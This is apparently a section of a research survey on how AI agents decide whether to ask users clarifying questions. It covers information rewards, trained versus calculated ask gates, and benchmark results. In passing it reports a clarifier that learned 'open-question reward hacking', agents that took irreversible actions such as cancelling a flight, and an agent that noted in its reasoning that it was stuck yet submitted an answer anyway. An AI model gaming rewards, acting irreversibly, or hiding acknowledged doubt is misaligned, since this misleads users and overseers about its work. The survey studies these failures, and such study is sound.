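Both models became too ready to ask. On IN3, a separate set of instructions, the original model answered every clear request directly, but the trained models did so only 62.5% and 50% of the time. All the reported rates for clear requests are multiples of one-eighth, so IN3 may contain as few as eight clear requests. Still, this reward should produce over-asking, because the training requests all had details missing or false claims added, which gave the models little chance to learn when a question is unnecessary.

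### How an information reward can teach over-asking

In principle, a reward for information alone, like an entropy gate, wrongly favours asking about the colour of a report's cover over the recipient. Without a penalty for each question, a model that asks both questions gets more reward than one that asks only about the recipient. CIGAsk partly avoids this by measuring the probability of the correct answer, so a question about the colour gets no reward unless that answer depends on it. Deng and colleagues' reward covers the whole goal, including trivial details.

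This problem appeared in their preliminary experiments. The first simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its goal when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The clarifier soon learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards but produced unnatural loops and failed on more complex tasks. The researchers fixed this by training with a stricter simulated user that replies "No, that's all" to vague questions. *InfoPO* (2026), which also rewards information, calls this risk "open-question reward hacking" and checks for it by comparing the rewards of specific and generic questions.

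*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version was rewarded for making the necessary calls and not penalised for any others. It made 18.3 calls per question when about 3.2 were needed, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering. When the rewards also took account of unnecessary calls, the number came within 0.1 of what was needed. A model could learn to ask users too many questions in the same way, and unlike extra tool calls, those questions would tire people.

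Information rewards don't always lead to over-asking. With the strict simulated user, Deng and colleagues' clarifier asked less after training than before, and CIGAsk rarely asked when trained with only its answer and information rewards. Training with a simulated user that answers badly can also make a model ask too little. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. With this replacement, the share of ambiguous requests that the trained model asked about fell from 87% to 46%.

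*CLEAT* avoids the gap between information and value by rewarding the result of the task. From the same point in a conversation, it runs the agent several times with a particular question and several times without it, then takes the difference between the average results. The agent can still ask other questions in both sets of runs, so a question that is useful only together with another can earn credit if the agent goes on to ask the second one. One-step lookahead would give the first question no value. How well the agent uses answers also affects the difference and changes during training, so *CLEAT* keeps re-estimating the difference. In all six comparisons, updating the estimates gave better results than freezing them.

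### Trained and calculated gates

A calculated gate subtracts a penalty for asking each time it makes a decision. In a trained gate, the penalty is usually part of the reward and affects decisions only through what the model learned. For example, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives 0.3 for a question about a real obstacle and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards alone, asking has a positive expected reward when the question has more than a 25% chance of addressing a real obstacle. To reduce interruptions, a designer would have to change the reward values and retrain the model.

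Suppose a model was trained on routine reports with a question cost of 1, so it asks when it is less than 90% sure of the recipient. For a busy user whose cost is 3, the threshold should be 70%. A calculated gate can adjust once it is given the new cost, but the trained model will still ask this user when it is 80% sure. This argument is based on how training works, not on an experiment. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* similarly notes that fine-tuning methods typically assume fixed costs for the user.

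Rules that calculate whether to ask don't always adapt well either. In the animal game, Dong and colleagues' agent asked about as often when the penalty for asking was five times higher.

Training doesn't have to fix the cost of asking permanently. SGP (Berant and colleagues, 2025), which Li and colleagues compare with CIGAsk, trains a model to follow an adjustable cost setting. CLEAT trains a small separate model to predict the value of a question and asks only if the prediction is above zero. A designer could raise that threshold for a busy user without retraining, but this wouldn't affect questions the main agent asks on its own.

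A trained gate needs much less computation per request than a calculated one. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses a calculated gate to create training data. Several language models answer each request, and if the entropy of their answers is at least 0.45, the request counts as ambiguous unless another model overrides this. The method then picks the question that reduces entropy most. A single model learns to reproduce these decisions in one step after deployment. It also inherits the 0.45 threshold, which does not account for how serious a mistake would be.

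Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied more of users' preferences than a fine-tuned agent and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. CLEAT, using the small model Qwen3-4B, scored higher than a value-of-information gate in all ten of its tests. Part of CLEAT's lead comes from training the agent to do the tasks better, since the agent improved even with the separate model switched off. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of gate the same trained agent, then vary the penalty for asking without retraining either gate.

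## What benchmarks show about when AI agents ask

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can ask their users questions, but according to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* they rarely do so at the right time. Several recent benchmarks measure how often agents ask too much, too little or about the wrong things when the language model itself decides whether to ask.

### Planning with missing facts

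*From Questions to Decisions* presents Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling machines. The agent gets a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An "operator", either a person or a simulated user, knows several facts about today that the records lack. In one task, the agent plans the morning's rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00.

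The agent can ask questions and run an optimization solver before it submits a plan. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can learn a vehicle's return time by asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but learns nothing from "Any other constraints?" The agent is told that its first plan is the one that counts. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, and the benchmark scores the last version separately.

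The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The regret of a hidden fact h is then

$$\Delta_h = \min_{x} \max\{\ell(x;\ \text{without } h),\ \ell(x;\ \text{with } h)\},$$

where ℓ is the loss of plan x. In words, it is the worst loss that the safest plan can still suffer if the agent doesn't know whether h holds.

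Suppose the shortest routes total 100 km according to the records, but 120 km if vehicle 1 has to return early. The 100 km plan has a loss of 1 if the vehicle has to return early. The 120 km plan works either way, but has a loss of 0.2 if the vehicle doesn't have to return early. The 120 km plan is the safest, so the regret is 0.2.

Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on probabilities. If the agent thinks the early return has probability p, acting without asking loses it 0.2(1 − p) on average with the long plan, or p with the short one. The value of a truthful answer is the smaller of these two numbers. It peaks at about 0.17 when p is 1/6 and is only 0.02 when p is 0.02. When there are only two possibilities, the value of information can't exceed the regret, and a fact with high regret may still not be worth asking about if it is unlikely.

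Even a fact that reduces profit can have zero regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so learning the price in advance can't improve the plan. The true price of maltose does change the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

The tasks contain 235 hidden facts. Of these, 131 change the best plan once the agent knows the others, and 95 are look-alikes, which resemble the relevant facts but cause zero regret if the agent doesn't know them. For example, in the task with two vehicles, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best whether or not the agent knows this. Each look-alike causes zero regret both on its own and when the agent knows everything else. Requiring both keeps most facts that matter only in combination from being counted as look-alikes.

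### What the planning agents asked

When the agents had all the facts from the start, 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% of their first plans when they had to ask.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Relevant facts learned | Look-alikes learned | Last plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
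| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

GLM-5.3 Flash clearly asked too little. The other three models asked regularly but learned relevant facts only slightly more often than look-alikes. These figures include facts the operator volunteered. Through questions that targeted them, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of the look-alikes.

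On 17 larger tasks, the preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes. Over all 43 tasks, it asked about eight questions per task, which targeted roughly two hidden facts, so most of its questions turned up none. Some of those may still have been worth asking, since confirming that a record is correct can also be useful.

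For the same reason, a question about a look-alike isn't always over-asking. The regret for vehicle 2's return time is based on the difference between the recorded time and 10:40. But an agent that asks doesn't know the answer will be 10:40, and a reply of "9:00" might have required a different plan. Even an ideal agent would therefore ask about some look-alikes, though it could use its solver to see which return times would disrupt its plan and ask about those first. *From Questions to Decisions* suggests such an agent as a future baseline. Without one, it is hard to say how far the models fall short of the best possible performance.

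The results come from one run per task, and the margins of error are wide. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval is 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for look-alikes. The effect of missing information is much larger than this uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask.

The final plans give a misleading picture of how well the models asked questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek started with very different losses but ended with almost the same loss after rejections, and GLM improved considerably without asking many questions. Huang and colleagues point to a similar problem in MediQ, a medical test in which a 30-billion-parameter model gets about 60% to 70% of the answers right from the incomplete information alone.

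### What people say after a wrong plan

The operator affects the results too. In *From Questions to Decisions*, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. When they replied to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint but left out the fact that would correct it. A default simulated user left out that fact in 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

The choice between asking first and letting the user correct a mistake depends partly on how much the correction would reveal. If the report can only be for Sam Lee or Sam Patel, the agent can work out the right recipient from "No, that's wrong." If it could be for any of sixteen colleagues, the same reply leaves fifteen possibilities. An agent that expects every correction to include the right answer will overestimate the value of acting first and ask too little.

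The main tests used a more realistic simulated operator, built from the human sessions. This operator left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies after a wrong plan. On the 24 smaller tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible 16 times with this operator and 14 times with the default one, but only once or twice when the operator supplied all the facts at the start. Whether the agent has to ask therefore affects first plans much more than which operator it asks. The participants in the human sessions worked from notes on a screen, so their replies may differ from those of a dispatcher who has a driver waiting.

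### Penalising both kinds of error

Unlike Ask2Decide, HiL-Bench penalises extra questions. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. In one task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. Another is about schools in northern California, but the schools it lists are in the south. The agent can't solve a task without resolving every such gap, or "blocker".

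A language model plays the human. It supplies the missing detail if a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The benchmark then calculates recall, the share of blockers the agent resolved, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

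An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The table gives the results when the agents could ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Database: recall | Database: precision | Database: solved | Software: recall | Software: precision | Software: solved |
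|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 17.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 39.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 9.4% |

With complete information, the same models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. The two GPT models mostly asked too few questions. Gemini resolved more of the database blockers, but almost two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant. On the software tasks, Claude missed most of the blockers, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant, so an agent can ask too many questions and still miss the information it needs.

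The fall in solved tasks looks larger than the recall figures would suggest because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. If a task has four blockers and the agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it resolves all four only 14% of the time. Over three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks.

Ask-F1 implies an ask gate of its own. Suppose an agent has asked n questions and resolved m of k blockers, each with a different question. Its score is then 2m/(n + k). One more question adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and, if it has probability π of resolving another blocker, an average of 2π to the top. The expected score therefore rises only if

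$$\pi > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Ask-F1}.$$

An agent that has resolved two of four blockers with two questions scores 0.67, so it should ask again only if the question has more than a one-in-three chance of resolving another. This threshold doesn't depend on the burden of a question or the harm from a mistake. That is reasonable inside the benchmark, where every blocker makes the task fail, but an agent trained to maximise the score would have no reason to be more careful with salary data than with a routine report.

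Another way to penalise both errors is to test each task in two versions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent has to get both versions right to score, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of the pairs. Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a flight when the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

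### When more questions help

Whether an agent asks too much also depends on the task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to create 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents on each version several times and classified the omission as "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably filled in the missing detail.

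The table shows how often agents asked at least one question, and how many percentage points their success rate rose when they could ask. A task again counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tool use: asked | Tool use: gain | Code repair: asked | Code repair: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 81% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 11% | 0 |
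| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 12% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 0% | −1 |

On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked roughly twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same gain, which suggests it asked too many. On code repair, GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked often and the only one that gained much. All these agents were told that information might be missing, so they probably asked more than they would in ordinary use.

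Pu and colleagues also used a language model to look for faults in the attempts that included questions. It found over-clarification, which covers repeated questions, questions about details already in the request, and sets of three or more questions that achieved little, in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It found too little clarification in 21% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. These last two figures understate under-asking because they leave out attempts with no questions.

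The most common fault was putting several questions in one message. The judge marked this as poor wording, although it can mean fewer interruptions for the user.

In another test, Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. The gain here is the percentage-point increase in the share of intermediate checks the agent passed.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain |
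|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on something else but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The model asked less when the user's time seemed more valuable, and it mostly dropped the less useful questions. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. The model asked far more when the omission was outcome-critical and the user was waiting (0.99 questions per attempt) than when the omission was benign and the user was busy (0.22). A prompt can therefore move a model's implicit threshold for asking in the right direction, but the designer can't tell from the wording where the threshold will end up.

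### Recognising a gap and acting on it

Agents that ask too little may not notice that information is missing, or they may notice and carry on. HiL-Bench used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly failed because they acted on wrong beliefs. In the database tasks, for example, wrong beliefs accounted for 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures, and the option to ask barely changed the pattern. Claude more often detected a problem. In 45% of the cases where it strayed from the request, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

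Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used separate agents to look for missing information and to write the code. On vague versions of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, this system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. It asked few questions about simple bugs and more about complex ones. The improvement suggests that some agents can notice what is missing but fail to ask because they are busy with the task.

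The choice of benchmark may hide some cases where agents fail to ask. HiL-Bench avoids SWE-bench Verified because frontier models have memorised many of its problems, and a model that remembers the fix can fill in a missing detail without asking.

Under-asking also appears outside agent work. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten language models on 6,120 conversations with six types of simulated user and found that the models consistently asked for clarification too little. Its remedy, ClarifyAgent, likewise splits the work into stages, including identifying the type of user, tracking what remains unclear and planning the next move.

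### How the value of an answer changes during a task

The timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues used 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, four models and more than 6,000 runs. To separate the effect of timing from the models' ability to ask, the researchers stopped the agents from asking questions and inserted the missing information as a message from the user. The message arrived after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model normally needed with complete instructions.

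In their formula for how late answers lose value, C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact, and

$$VoI(t) \le VoI(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big).$$

If half the work so far depends on which year the user meant, learning the year is now worth at most half as much as it was at the start.

For tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, asking had lost most of its value by 30% of the way through the task. The table shows success rates for other kinds of missing information. In the table, "source" means a file or system the agent has to use.

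| Missing information | Never missing | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Source, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Rule or limit, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

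Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than none. The table supports this only for tool use, and only weakly, since the gap between 0.25 and 0.33 amounts to about two successes across 28 combinations of model and task. In code repair, even information that arrived 90% of the way through was better than none, perhaps because an agent can still rewrite a patch before submitting it. Some repair tasks also took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same point. In a statistical test, clarification was clearly better than none only for outcome-critical omissions, and only up to 30% of the way through.

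In the separate sessions where agents could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Both would be late for the tool-use tasks with unclear goals. But these sessions involved simulated office work, where agents succeeded so rarely even with complete instructions that the timing of the answer made no clear difference, so the results don't show that asking earlier would have helped.

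An agent can't ask everything at the start, because some gaps become visible only during the work. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it couldn't. For example, it couldn't ask which of seven rating columns to use until it had seen them.

An agent can therefore ask now, act without asking, or work a little longer and then decide. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 1 and the agent has a 30% chance of finding the answer in a file during its next few steps. Waiting reduces the expected penalty by 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if those steps lower the answer's value by less than 0.3. Reading files rarely lowers it that much, but building a table on a guess often does. The value-of-information rules tested so far compare asking with committing to an answer, so they leave out asking later.

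### What a value gate could fix

None of these benchmarks evaluated an agent that used a value-of-information test, but the agents' failures suggest where one would help. It should reduce needless questions, including those in *LHAW* about details the agents could reliably infer. It should also help when an agent recognises that information is missing but submits an answer anyway, because a fixed rule would then determine whether it asks. This second benefit requires the agent's probabilities to reflect the doubt in its written reasoning.

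The agent in Ask2Decide has a solver, so a gate could also change one entry in the records at a time, solve the problem again, and have the agent ask about the entries that affect the plan most. About two-thirds of the hidden facts change a number in the records or make a listed object unavailable, so this search could find them. The agent would still have to guess which values are plausible.

Another quarter of the hidden facts are rules or requirements missing from the records, such as a 25-minute limit on each ride. Changing existing entries won't lead the agent to ask about a missing rule. The agent has to know from experience that ride services often have such limits. A gate can only evaluate the questions the model proposes, so it wouldn't help an agent that never thinks of the right one. It also wouldn't help much with the GPT models' failures in HiL-Bench, because an agent that is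 certain of a wrong belief calculates that asking has no value.

The simulated users in Ask2Decide and HiL-Bench refuse to answer general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about today?" This stops agents from getting all the facts at once, but it may also make an unexpected fact harder to find than it would be with a real user, whose answer might reveal the missing rule.

The order of questions can also matter. Huang and colleagues used diagnostic guidelines in which one finding determines which test is relevant next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they eventually obtained all the information. But on their tasks in general, a wrong first question did little harm if the model kept looking for relevant facts. A gate that estimates the value of one question at a time might stop the model from looking further when the remaining facts are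 useful only together.

Some agents fail even after they have the answers. On the 17 larger tasks in Ask2Decide, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 even when given every fact. For such an agent, an accurate gate would recommend fewer questions, because it would count only the improvement the agent can achieve with the answer.
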